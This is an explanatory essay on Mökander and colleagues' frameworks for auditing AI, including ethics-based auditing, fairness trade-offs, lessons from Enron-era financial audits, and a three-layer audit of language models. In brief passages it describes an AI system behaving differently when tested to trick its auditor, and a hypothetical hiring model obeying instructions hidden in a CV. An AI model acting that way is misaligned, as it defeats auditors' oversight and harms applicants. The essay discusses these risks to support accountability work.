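# Jakob Mökander and colleagues on auditing AI: their frameworks and what they take from older kinds of audit

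## What is ethics-based auditing, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Ethics-based auditing is a structured process for checking whether an organisation, or an automated system it runs, has behaved in line with stated ethical principles. It is one of several proposals for auditing AI that apply the methods of accountants and safety inspectors to software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a diagnosis. By 2020 regulators, accounting firms and start-ups were drafting such schemes. Jakob Mökander, who began publishing on the subject at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2021, produced one of the fuller academic versions.

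Mökander wrote his doctorate on ethics-based auditing under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had earlier compared the many published sets of AI principles. He is now director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Jakob Mökander*. His co-authors include Jessica Morley and Mariarosaria Taddeo on the main 2021 paper, Maria Axente on a follow-up about putting ethics-based auditing into practice, and Jonas Schuett and Hannah Rose Kirk on a later framework for language models.

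In the main paper, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) point out that more than 75 companies, governments and other bodies had published guidelines for AI, but that industry lacked both the tools and the incentives to put them into practice in a way an outsider could verify. The guidelines mostly agree on five principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, be just, and be able to explain what the system does. Hardly anyone objects to these principles, but programmers have trouble acting on them. Software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but had little to do with their daily work.

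Vague principles also leave room for abuse. The paper takes three kinds from Floridi's earlier work: "ethics shopping" (picking whichever principles justify what a company already does), "ethics bluewashing" (making unsupported ethical claims), and "ethics lobbying" (using voluntary ethics to delay legislation).

Automation makes the gap matter more. A loan officer told to treat customers fairly can interpret the instruction case by case, whereas software applies an interpretation that somebody fixed in advance, perhaps without noticing. Mökander's thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), gives the example of Amazon's recruitment tool. Amazon had trained it on past résumés, mostly from men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing words associated with women, although nobody had chosen that rule. Amazon said its recruiters never relied on the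 tool alone, and the company dropped it after a year.

### What counts as an audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the result to those concerned. Every audit needs a baseline, which is the law, standard or set of principles that the auditor compares the evidence against. In ethics-based auditing, the baseline is a set of ethical principles that the organisation has adopted voluntarily and that go beyond what the law requires. The term "ethics-based" deliberately refers to this baseline, not to the auditor's conduct.

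An audit can examine a person, a department or an automated decision-making system. Mökander and colleagues use that last term to cover the decision model, the code and data that run it, and the setting in which people use it. They include the setting because most serious failures of such systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, so an auditor who reads only the code will miss them.

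A lender might use a scoring system to approve personal loans and publish a code of conduct promising fair treatment. An audit would gather evidence on whether the lender keeps that promise. In certification, a third party issues a document attesting that the lender has met some standard. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but a company can also audit itself for internal purposes without certifying anything.

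The auditing schemes that Mökander and colleagues reviewed converge on a procedure of roughly eight steps. The lender would describe what the scoring system is for, set verifiable criteria, and disclose what data it uses and who is involved. It would then assess the effects on borrowers and others, consider whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, and test whether the system is reliable, safe and transparent. Finally, it would document the results and repeat the process periodically.

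Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. A functionality audit examines the rationale for decisions, such as why the lender scores applicants on these factors at all. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit measures how the outputs affect people, for instance how many applicants from each neighbourhood the system turns down and how badly the rejections hurt them. The 2021 paper recommends combining all three, which seems right, since clean code can carry out a bad policy and even a sensible policy can have effects that nobody foresaw.

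Audits can also be divided into compliance audits, in which the auditor compares the system with a fixed baseline, and risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Mökander and Axente (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, accept both as ethics-based auditing if the organisation undertakes them voluntarily and aims to show that it keeps to values beyond the legal minimum. Risk audits fit this definition loosely. Mökander (2023) holds in the review *Auditing of AI* that auditing requires a predefined baseline, which open-ended questions do not provide.

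A separate function within the organisation conducts an internal audit, and an independent third party conducts an external one. In both cases the auditor must be outside the regular chain of command, partly to prevent collusion and partly to make clear afterwards who was responsible for a failure.

### Who does what

The 2021 paper gives management, auditor and regulator separate jobs. Management must find and carry out the steps that make the system ethically sound, and hiring an auditor does not shift that duty. The auditor verifies what the company claims about its processes and systems, and makes sure enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a person the system has turned down. Regulators monitor organisations on behalf of the government and the people affected. In the authors' view, regulators should also keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions and to authorise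 the independent agencies that do the auditing.

The auditor also has the less conventional task of getting developers and managers to deliberate about ethics while they can still change the product. Mökander and Axente list eleven "intervention points" where this could happen. Most concern the organisation rather than the software: its value statements, codes of conduct, ethics boards, stakeholder consultation, staff training, pay and performance criteria, and channels for whistle-blowers. The rest concern the product's development, deployment, periodic audits and the monitoring of its outputs. For example, the auditor asks what behaviour the pay and performance criteria encourage, and whether the monitoring of outputs raises an alarm when decisions drift outside a set tolerance.

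Many companies already have most of these things, so Mökander and Axente present auditing as a way to connect existing controls rather than add a new layer. They call it "soft yet formal" because no law requires it, but the company writes it down and communicates it officially, as it would a budget. They suggest that regulators could still fine companies that publish misleading information about their systems, much as food law forbids labelling meat as vegetarian without obliging anyone to sell vegetarian food.

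### Seven criteria for a good audit

Mökander and colleagues draw seven criteria from their survey of early schemes. An earlier commentary by Mökander and Floridi (2021), *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, had five. The longer paper adds traceability and accountability, the two that give an outsider something to check.

A *holistic* audit treats the system as part of a larger arrangement of people, rules and machines. Our invented lender would have to consult borrowers and staff, and compare the scoring system with the loan officers it replaced, because judging whether an output is biased requires some knowledge of the alternatives. A *traceable* audit needs a record of who decided what during design and why. The lender need not publish all of it, since full disclosure could expose personal data or trade secrets. For the audit to be *accountable*, the lender would break its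 fair-lending policy into tasks, name a person responsible for each, give whistle-blowers a way to report problems, and set proportionate penalties for breaches.

In a *strategic* audit, the auditor checks whether incentives match stated values. If the lender promises responsible lending but pays its analysts by the number of loans approved, the auditor should report the mismatch. *Continuous* auditing means monitoring the outputs after launch, because a system that passed in January may behave differently by June if the applicants or the model have changed. *Driving re-design* means using the auditor's findings in the next version of the system.

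The remaining criterion, *dialectic*, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. An audit, the authors write, "does not provide an answer sheet but a playbook", and the auditor works with the system's owners to make sure they have asked the right questions and answered them adequately. That is probably the best way to learn how a scoring system works. But an auditor who helps shape the lender's methods will later be judging partly their own advice, and an audit is by definition independent. The authors recognise that auditors may go easy on clients, and propose revoking the licences of both auditor and system owner when a system fails. This would require a licensing authority, and they note that no clear institutional structure for these audits existed yet.

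The authors call the criteria aspirational and doubt that any company will meet all seven at once.

### Why an audit cannot choose the values

Even if the lender meets every criterion and has promised to be "fair", it still has to decide what the word means. The literature contains more than six definitions, according to the 2021 paper, and three of them are enough to make the choice difficult. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups. *Equality of opportunity* requires that, among people who would repay, the same share get a loan in each group. *Individual fairness* requires the lender to treat similar people similarly.

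Suppose the invented lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and somehow knows that 60 in A and 40 in B would repay.

| Lending rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Would repay but refused | Would not repay but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 50% of each group | 50 | 50 | 10, all in A | 10, all in B |
| Approve 60% of each group | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20, all in B |

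Approving exactly those who would repay gives approval rates of 60% in A and 40% in B, which satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity. Approving 50% of each group satisfies demographic parity, but 10 people in A who would have repaid go without a loan, and 10 people in B take on a debt they will not repay. It also fails equality of opportunity, because 50 of the 60 good borrowers in A get a loan (83%), compared with all 40 in B.

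Mökander and colleagues describe the three definitions as mutually exclusive, which is slightly too strong for the first two. As the last row of the table shows, approving 60 people in each group satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but results in 20 bad loans. If it makes any loans, the lender cannot satisfy both without making some bad ones. If individual fairness also means treating people with the same repayment prospects alike, only policies that ignore repayment altogether, such as a lottery or a loan for everyone, satisfy all three definitions.

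An auditor can check any of these rules once the lender has chosen one. But the auditor cannot choose between them from the evidence alone, because the choice depends on who should lose out: good borrowers in A, people in B who end up with debts they cannot pay, or the lender. The example also leaves out that real lenders cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor can therefore check approval rates easily but has to estimate equality of opportunity. A company that wants a clean report has a reason to prefer the definition of fairness it can most easily show it meets.

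Mökander and Floridi accept that an audit cannot settle the matter, because ranking incompatible definitions "remains a fundamentally political question". They argue that an audit can still make an implicit choice explicit, give the people affected a voice, and produce a resolution that is publicly defensible, even if imperfect. In the 2021 paper they go further, arguing that for auditing purposes, which definition the company applies matters less than whether it communicates and justifies the choice.

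The first part of this reply is convincing, because a lender that has to write down "we equalise approval rates, and we accept these costs" gives its critics a specific position to dispute, which critics of Amazon's tool never had. The second part is weaker, because it asks a private company to settle what Mökander and Axente themselves call a political question, and the people in group A who lose their loans may not care how well the company explains its choice. Mökander and Axente partly address this by recommending that regulators give guidance on how to rank conflicting definitions in different situations, which moves some of the decision to a body with a better claim to make it.

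A choice is also publicly defensible only if the public hears about it. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), an interview study of 34 people working in the field across seven countries, found that such audits tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement, measures of success and external reporting. Interviews cannot show how common these problems are across all audits, but Mökander and colleagues' reply depends on stakeholder involvement and external reporting.

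### Conceptual and technical constraints

In their 2021 paper, Mökander and colleagues describe the fairness problem as one of several conceptual constraints, which neither better technology nor a political decision will easily remove. People who agree on broad principles can still disagree about what they require. Other values conflict too. For example, using more personal data may improve a public service but invade people's privacy. Indirect and long-term harms are hard to measure, and turning social life into numbers leaves out local knowledge. In his thesis, Mökander later added another constraint, the difficulty of deciding which systems an audit should cover.

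Mökander and colleagues expect further research to ease the technical constraints on ethics-based auditing. Complex models are hard to interpret, and the available tools are of limited help. A tool can show how much an applicant's income contributed to a score, but it may not reveal that a seemingly neutral input, such as a postcode, is a proxy for ethnicity. Auditing can also expose sensitive data, and in 2021 most auditing schemes did not protect users' data from the outside auditor.

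Two more technical constraints concern time. Many software teams work in short cycles and change the product constantly, which makes it hard to check against requirements fixed at the start. Tools that record snapshots of a program as it develops can help, but auditors cannot vouch for future versions. Test results may also not hold in real use, because these systems' behavior depends on the data and surroundings they encounter. Mökander and colleagues therefore want auditors to supplement laboratory tests with controlled trials in the live system. For the lender, that would mean trying a new scoring rule on real applicants.

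## What do these frameworks take from financial, safety and discrimination audits?

Mökander and his co-authors built their frameworks largely from methods that other professions already used. His 2023 review describes three traditions, in which accountants check company finances, inspectors check workplaces and food, and social scientists test for discrimination. He also warns that analogies can bring in unexamined assumptions from another field. That warning applies to his own borrowings, especially the idea that auditors can work closely with the companies they judge and stay independent.

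### Financial auditing

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for "a hearing", because Roman officials examined spoken accounts. In the Middle Ages, auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money for others. The modern profession dates from 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. By then, professional managers ran large industrial companies with shareholders' money, and the shareholders needed a way to find out how the managers used it.

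Auditors originally checked compliance by comparing past transactions with a fixed baseline. From the 1980s they also assessed a company's processes, looked for business risks and advised management on improvements. Mökander and colleagues apply both approaches to AI. In their 2023 paper on language models, they argue that compliance audits alone cannot give enough assurance, because standards are still unsettled and one model can serve many purposes. But in financial auditing, the move towards risk also made accountants partly advisers, which later became a problem.

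Financial auditors usually check a sample rather than everything. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the invented lender's past decisions at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the past decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But the sample is much weaker evidence about later decisions if the model or the applicants change. In his thesis, Mökander accepts that nobody yet knows how well sampling works on systems that keep learning.

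Mökander also draws on *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort rather than to catch fraud. Mökander reads this hopefully: even if no audit can remove every risk from an AI system, a regular and open procedure can help parties with competing interests trust one another. But Power was criticizing the spread of auditing. The comfort is only worth having if the auditors would have reported a problem had there been one, and reassuring people about a harmful system is worse than not auditing it at all.

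Power's other idea is that auditors must be independent of the organisation they examine, yet work best when they share a goal with it. According to Mökander, the profession responded with the "three lines of defence", in which management, internal auditors and external auditors have separate duties but all work to keep the organisation in line with its stakeholders' interests. At the invented lender, managers would test the scoring model, internal auditors would check those tests, and an outside firm would check both.

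The more common version of this model counts risk and compliance staff as the second line and internal auditors as the third, and leaves out external auditors. In that version the company employs everyone in the three lines of defence, so a lender could have all three and still have no outsider looking at its scoring system.

The analogy also weakens because different people want the audits. Shareholders want financial audits, and if they dislike what an auditor finds, they can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Mökander notes that the demand for legally required AI audits comes from policymakers, who act partly to keep their political legitimacy. The difference seems larger than he allows, because a borrower whom the scoring system wrongly rejects has no vote at the lender and may never learn that an audit took place.

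### Safety auditing

Safety audits began in response to dangerous working conditions in industrial Britain. Workers formed unions and demanded better treatment, and audits became one way to hold employers to account. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law.

Mökander draws three lessons from this history. The first is to use several methods, as safety auditors do when they combine checklists with interviews and inspections. The second is to look at the organisation's culture, since accidents, like failures of automated systems, seldom start with a broken part. Food safety auditors, for example, test products for toxic substances but concentrate on sanitation, transport and staff training. An AI auditor could similarly ask whether the lender's analysts feel able to delay a launch when a test goes badly, which inspecting the code would not reveal.

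The third lesson is that an audit is only as strong as the institutions behind it. Safety auditors are members of, or certified by, bodies such as the British Safety Council and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and they follow recognised international standards. In 2023, Mökander found that AI auditing still had nothing as rigorous.

Mökander acknowledges that safety audits reduce accidents but never eliminate them, and that they can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and creates a false sense of security. Auditors also depend on the company for evidence. He expects evidence to be even harder to get in AI audits, where companies can cite intellectual property and privacy as reasons to withhold it.

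A company may also cheat. Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust during emissions tests, and Mökander and colleagues warned in 2021 that an AI system might likewise trick its auditor. Software can behave differently when it is being tested, a problem factory inspectors don't usually face. Managers can tidy up a factory before an inspection, but the machines run the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

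### Discrimination studies

Social scientists use "audit study" to mean a kind of field experiment. The researcher varies one characteristic at random, sends real or fictitious people into an ordinary situation, and measures how others respond. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, giving some white-sounding names and others black-sounding ones. The résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not easily explain the gap.

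The method transfers well to software, and in one respect works better there. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may become suspicious, but an auditor can give a scoring system the same application twice, change only the name, and compare the scores. If the system is open to the public, the auditor needs no permission from the company. Mökander calls this a "narrow" audit, because it examines outputs, and contrasts it with a "broad" audit of the processes a company uses to design and manage its systems. A narrow audit can show that a system discriminates, and a broad audit may reveal why, for instance because some people were left out of the training data.

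Mökander recommends combining the two, but he uses the term "audit study" loosely when he applies it to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 work. They found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. But they compared photographs of different people instead of randomly varying one characteristic, as an audit study does.

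An audit can also test the wrong thing. Changing the name on a loan application won't reveal discrimination if the system ignores names and relies on a proxy such as the postcode. A field experiment observes people in their normal surroundings, whereas an auditor who queries a model from outside sees only the software. If loan officers overrule the software mainly when it favours one group, the test will miss that discrimination.

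Audits also differ in purpose. Researchers who run audit studies often want to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction, while firms that sell audits to companies aim to reassure. Mökander sees a deep tension between these motives. The first leads to what he and his co-authors call adversarial audits of AI, in which the auditor tests a system without privileged access. The second leads to collaborative audits, in which the company gives the auditor that access.

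### Can an auditor collaborate and stay independent?

In the language-model paper, Mökander and colleagues want audits to be external and collaborative. They require external auditors because internal ones may collude with management, and because executives can ignore advice that threatens the business. They require collaboration because outsiders often cannot get the information they need, and because the developer usually has the most expertise and computing power. They cite earlier research as evidence that collaboration makes audits more effective. In the review, Mökander attributes the same point to Power's work on financial auditing, so this is one of the assumptions the frameworks take from accounting.

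Enron, an energy company audited by Arthur Andersen, was the seventh-largest publicly traded company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Neither the review's history of auditing nor the corresponding chapter of Mökander's thesis mentions the case, but others have applied it to AI. ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* (2021) uses it to argue for independent audits. Tech Policy Press' *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* recommends that companies count work on AI risk when they decide on bonuses and promotions.

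The best account of Enron's relationship with its auditor, Andersen, is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Members of the board's audit committee told investigators they had taken great comfort from it. The committee's chairman saw a significant benefit in having Andersen help design the company's most complex transactions from the start.

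These transactions included the "Raptors", entities that Enron set up to offset losses on its investments. A real hedge passes the risk to somebody else, but the Raptors' main asset was a claim on Enron's own shares, so they could not cover the losses if the share price fell far enough. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for advice on them. It later decided that the accounting method it had advocated broke the rules, and the correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

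Andersen failed even though it knew these deals intimately. It had many concerns about Enron's accounting, but board members said it never passed them on. The subcommittee found that the board had itself ignored numerous warning signs over several years. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner from his role overseeing the Enron work. When a senator asked the audit committee's chairman whether he had ever known auditors to admit that they were too close to management, he replied, "They would not last very long if they did that."

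Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that money had made the firm less vigilant. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported his argument that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1% of the fees of a $10 billion organisation. His arithmetic was right, since $52 million is about half of 1%, but the careers of the people doing the audit could still depend heavily on one client. Ramanna (2020), in *The real problem with accounting firms*, traces the problem to these individual incentives, because firms do not reward auditors who challenge clients. He was writing after the accounting scandal at the German payments company Wirecard, and he thought new British rules on auditor independence would not be enough.

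Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. It also requires the lead audit partners to rotate. According to the Journal of Accountancy, firms may still sell tax services and other permitted services to audit clients if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

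This suggests dividing what Mökander and colleagues call collaboration by whether it makes auditors less independent. A developer can give auditors access to its models, documents and staff without compromising their independence. It can also explain how its systems work, although the auditors should check the explanation. Auditors become less independent when they help design what they will later judge, or when the developer can replace them for an unwelcome finding. The 2021 framework asks auditors and system owners to work together, which blurs the line between designing a system and judging it. An auditor can report that the lender's model treats one group badly and leave the repair to somebody else. If the auditor also designs the repair, a different firm should audit the result.

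Strictly separating auditing a system from fixing it has a drawback, since the people who found a fault often know best how to fix it. That drawback may be large in AI, where few people can audit an advanced model. The separation still seems justified for systems that could do serious harm.

Mökander and colleagues propose safeguards that include keeping auditors outside the chain of command and having companies publish at least a summary of audits of finished products. They also propose revoking both sides' licences when a system fails, which would give auditors a strong reason to speak up. But as written, this proposal punishes failure rather than negligence, and even a careful audit cannot rule out failure. Auditors who could lose their livelihood over one accident might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it.

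Revoking a licence also removes an auditor from the market. Andersen stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, leaving four large accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A regulator with only two or three competent AI auditors to choose from might never dare to revoke a licence. Fines, suspensions and repeat audits by a second firm would be easier to use.

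### Who should do the auditing?

In the language-model paper, Mökander and colleagues list five possible arrangements for who should carry out the audits but do not choose among them. They give drawbacks only for private firms and a government agency. The weaknesses in the last three rows of the table follow from how each body gets its money and authority.

| Auditor | Who pays | Precedent | Main weakness |
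|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | The developer, which also chooses the firm | Accounting firms | Needs to stay on good terms with clients, so may collude |
| Government agency | Government, industry or both | US Food and Drug Administration | May slow innovation; other countries may not accept its judgement |
| Industry body | Member companies, through fees | British Safety Council | Members can press for lenient standards or leave |
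| Non-profit | Public grants and donations | Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry | Unstable funding; no power to demand access |
| International organisation | Member countries | International Atomic Energy Agency | Governments must agree on its powers |

One advantage of using private firms is that competition pushes them to keep up with a fast-moving technology. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, where Mökander's co-author Maria Axente worked on responsible AI, already sell AI assurance. But relying on private auditors failed at Enron, and Sarbanes-Oxley's consulting rules cover the auditors of public companies' accounts, not AI auditors as such.

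Mökander and his colleagues have changed their preferred approach. In 2021 they doubted the objectivity of internal auditors and professional firms, and thought an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, overseeing both system owners and auditors, would be a more plausible way to make audits mandatory. By 2023 they were urging like-minded developers to set up and fund an independent industry body that would conduct or commission audits.

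An industry body could start work without waiting for legislation and assign auditors so that no developer picks its own. But it could depend on each member's fees even more than Andersen depended on Enron's. If five developers paid equal fees, each would supply 20% of the budget, about 40 times Enron's share of Andersen's revenue. A developer unhappy with an audit could threaten to leave. To be independent, the body would need long-term funding commitments or a law that made membership compulsory.

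Financial auditing since Enron suggests a mix of private auditing and public oversight that the five options do not quite capture. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left private firms to do the audits and companies to pay for them, but it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register the firms, inspect their work and discipline them. A similar board for AI could keep the speed of private firms while making them accountable to someone other than the client. The firms would still have an incentive to please the clients who pay them, so the board would have to repeat some audits itself and compare the results.

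Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), also looked to older fields, including financial, environmental and health regulation. They found that audit systems vary widely in design, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. They put more weight than Mökander and colleagues on people with no ties to the company, and on the institutions they need to gain access and have their findings acted on. This is a useful corrective, because outsiders the company has neither hired nor invited have little reason to protect it. But outsiders without a legal right to access can examine only what a company releases, and the most dangerous problems may appear in unreleased models.

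Miles Brundage and colleagues take up that problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Third parties would check the developers' safety and security claims using deep but secure access to confidential information. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. The levels would help with Power's worry about empty comfort, because readers could see how thoroughly the auditor had checked before deciding how reassured to be. They do not settle who should choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor with the deepest access can still keep quiet, as Andersen did.

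## How does the three-layered approach to auditing large language models work?

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever a user types, which lets it summarise documents, translate, write code and answer questions. In their 2023 paper, Mökander and colleagues propose auditing such models at three levels. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model. A model audit examines the model itself, after initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

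### Why one audit is not enough

Most earlier AI audits dealt with systems built for one task, such as reading medical scans or detecting corporate fraud. An auditor of the invented lender's scoring system knows what it is for, who uses it and whom it affects. Nobody knows these things about a language model when its developer finishes training it, because many other companies will then adapt it for purposes the developer may never hear about. An auditor therefore has no single purpose to assess and, before release, no effects to measure. Large models may also have abilities that nobody planned, which researchers call "emergent capabilities".

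Mökander and colleagues argue against waiting to check each finished product, because developers control some sources of harm, such as the choice of training data, and should take precautions against harm they can reasonably foresee. Starting earlier is also more practical. If a model misreads foreign qualifications, a hundred companies that build hiring tools on it would otherwise each have to discover the fault, and none of them could fix the model itself.

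To design their blueprint, Mökander and his colleagues reviewed 126 documents on auditing AI and compared existing methods with the problems that language models pose. They then looked for the smallest set of audits that would close the gaps, and refined the draft through more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, AI developers and policymakers. They call this kind of design "an art, not a science". The experts they interviewed could spot impractical ideas, but nobody ran the three audits on a real model, so there is no evidence in the paper of how many faults the audits would find.

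The blueprint rests on seven claims. Three are familiar from the comparison with older kinds of audit: checking compliance is not enough, outsiders must do the audits, and developers must cooperate. Outsiders matter especially here, because fierce competition and fast-growing capabilities give a company more reason to ignore its own auditors. The other four claims are:

- Auditors must examine the organisation as well as the technology, because some problems, such as badly chosen training data, start long before there is a product to test.
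- Technical audits need new methods, because the existing ones assume a defined task in a defined setting.
- Model audits will play a key role, because a developer that cannot foresee every use can at least tell other companies where the model is weak.
- Monitoring must continue after release, because models can show unexpected abilities in use and some keep learning from new data.

The last reason applies to fewer models than it may seem. As Mökander and colleagues acknowledge, a model does not learn from what users type once its developer has frozen it, though its users and the software around it still change.

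### What each layer examines

The three audits need different amounts of access. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale from Adriano Koshiyama and colleagues, which runs from public information, through access to the model itself, to everything the developer knows.

In a **governance audit**, the auditor reviews whether the developer's management and quality controls can catch the risks particular to language models, since in-house experts may overlook flaws in their own work. The auditor also establishes an audit trail, a dated record of what the model is for, what data went into it, and how the developer trained and tested it. Developers already have formats for this, such as "model cards" and, for training data, "datasheets". It would be safer for the developer to write these records and the auditor to check them, so that the auditor isn't reviewing its own work, as Enron's auditor was.

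The auditor's remaining task is to map who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues point out that companies quickly improved their systems after Buolamwini and Gebru published their study of face classification. This suggests that the companies could have fixed the fault earlier if somebody had been responsible for looking.

To do all this, auditors need access to documents, premises, staff and training data, under confidentiality agreements. The full report goes to the developer's managers and directors, who decide how to respond. Auditors can adapt parts of it for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the full report usually stays private. That is hard to reconcile with Mökander and colleagues' own remark that publishing results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes. A developer's directors could ignore a confidential report, as Enron's ignored warning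 signs. A public summary that left out security details would make the findings harder to ignore.

**Model audits** need full technical access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes. Since an auditor cannot test everything, Mökander and colleagues give three criteria for choosing what to test. The characteristic should bear on a social or ethical risk, it should carry over predictably to products built on the model, and auditors should be able to measure it with existing tools. They suggest four characteristics as a start:

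- *Performance* is how well the model does on a range of tasks. Auditors measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The authors warn that models soon match ordinary people on many benchmarks, after which the scores say little.
- *Robustness* is how well the model copes with unusual input, including text that somebody has written to mislead it.
- *Information security* is how hard it is to extract training data, such as names and social security numbers, from the model.
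- *Truthfulness* is how well the model can distinguish the real world from merely possible ones.

One such test, for information security, uses a metric called exposure to measure whether a model has memorised a rare sequence. Suppose the training data contains a random six-digit number planted for the test. The auditor ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the planted number comes first, the model has almost certainly memorised it, whereas a rank near 500,000 is no sign that it has. Developers can reduce memorisation with special training methods, but these usually make the model less accurate and slower to train.

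Performance is harder to summarise, because the auditor has to test many possible uses and combine the results. A model might score 95% on office correspondence and 60% on medical summaries. Weighted equally, the scores average 77.5%. If the auditor expects nine in ten users to write correspondence and weights the scores accordingly, the average is 91.5%. Neither average would help a hospital, so the auditor should report the separate scores as well as any average.

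The developer uses the results to improve the model and to set the terms on which other companies may use it. Those companies also need the results so they don't rely on the model for things it does badly.

**Application audits** combine a functionality audit with an impact audit. The functionality audit checks whether a product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses that the model's developer intended. The impact audit covers effects on people and the environment. Before launch, it involves trials in a controlled setting and careful thought about what could go wrong, and after launch, regular reviews of outputs.

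Mökander and colleagues think an outsider's access is usually enough here, sometimes along with the product's input data. That is true for testing how outputs change with inputs, but less convincing for measuring effects on real people, because the company that runs the product usually owns the records of what happened to them.

The authors want governance and model audits to be obligatory for every developer that releases language models, and application audits to be more selective.

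### One product, three audits

Suppose a developer has trained a general model, and a software company wants to build a hiring assistant on it. The assistant will summarise CVs and rank applicants for employers.

The governance auditor finds that the developer allows its model to summarise documents but not to reject job applicants without human review. The audit trail also shows that most of the training text came from English-speaking countries. The governance auditor passes both findings to the model auditor, who now has a reason to test the model on CVs from other countries. Tests show that the model summarises British and American CVs accurately but often leaves out foreign qualifications. It also sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a CV, such as a line telling it to rank the applicant first.

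The application auditor receives the list of prohibited uses and the report on the model's weaknesses. The hiring assistant automatically rejects the bottom half of applicants, which breaks the developer's terms, so the software company has to add a human reviewer. The auditor also checks whether the company has dealt with hidden instructions and foreign qualifications. The company has written a filter for hidden instructions and believes it has fixed the problem with foreign qualifications.

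Six months after launch, the records show that the assistant shortlists 30% of applicants with domestic degrees but only 15% of similarly experienced applicants with foreign ones. This result goes back to the developer, which retrains the model, and to the model auditor, who adds a harder test. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether anyone at the developer read the report and acted on it.

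Each audit in this example catches something that the others would probably miss. But the arrangement relies on three auditors and two companies passing on bad news. Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers make access to a model conditional on an application audit, which would give the software company a strong reason to cooperate. This cannot work for a model that anyone can download, since the developer has no access to withdraw. People also retrain and republish such models constantly, so an auditor may struggle to decide which version to examine.

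### Which risks the layers cover

To check their coverage, Mökander and colleagues use six areas of risk from a 2021 survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues.

| Risk area | Main layer | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Application | Whether a product treats groups unfairly where people use it |
| Leaks of private information | Governance and model | How the developer handled personal data, and whether outsiders can extract it |
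| Misinformation | Model | How often the model gives false answers |
| Malicious use | Governance | Who gets access to the model, and on what terms |
| Misplaced trust in humanlike systems | Application | How people behave when they use the product |
| Automation and environmental harm | Mostly none | A product's effects on the environment, but not the loss of jobs across an economy |

The boundaries between the layers are not strict. For example, a model audit can trace discrimination to biased training data, but only an application audit can determine whether a product discriminates, because what counts as unfair depends on the setting and the country.

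None of the three layers covers job losses. If a model translates so well that translators lose their work, it has not malfunctioned, and Mökander and colleagues leave the problem to social and political reform. Audits also cannot eliminate deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer failed to guard against.

Another risk can go unnoticed because each audit covers only one layer. If most employers buy hiring tools built on the same model, an applicant whom the model assesses wrongly may be rejected by all of them. Each application auditor would see one product with a small error rate. A model auditor might find the error without knowing how many employers depend on the model. A regulator would need to compare results across products to notice the problem.

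### Does a truthfulness score measure truthfulness?

Mökander and colleagues identify construct validity, the extent to which a metric measures what it is supposed to measure, as the conceptual weakness of model audits. Their own example illustrates the difficulty. In 2023 they suggested that auditors could measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas that gives each model a percentage score.

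Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote the questions in *TruthfulQA* to catch popular misconceptions. A typical question would be whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

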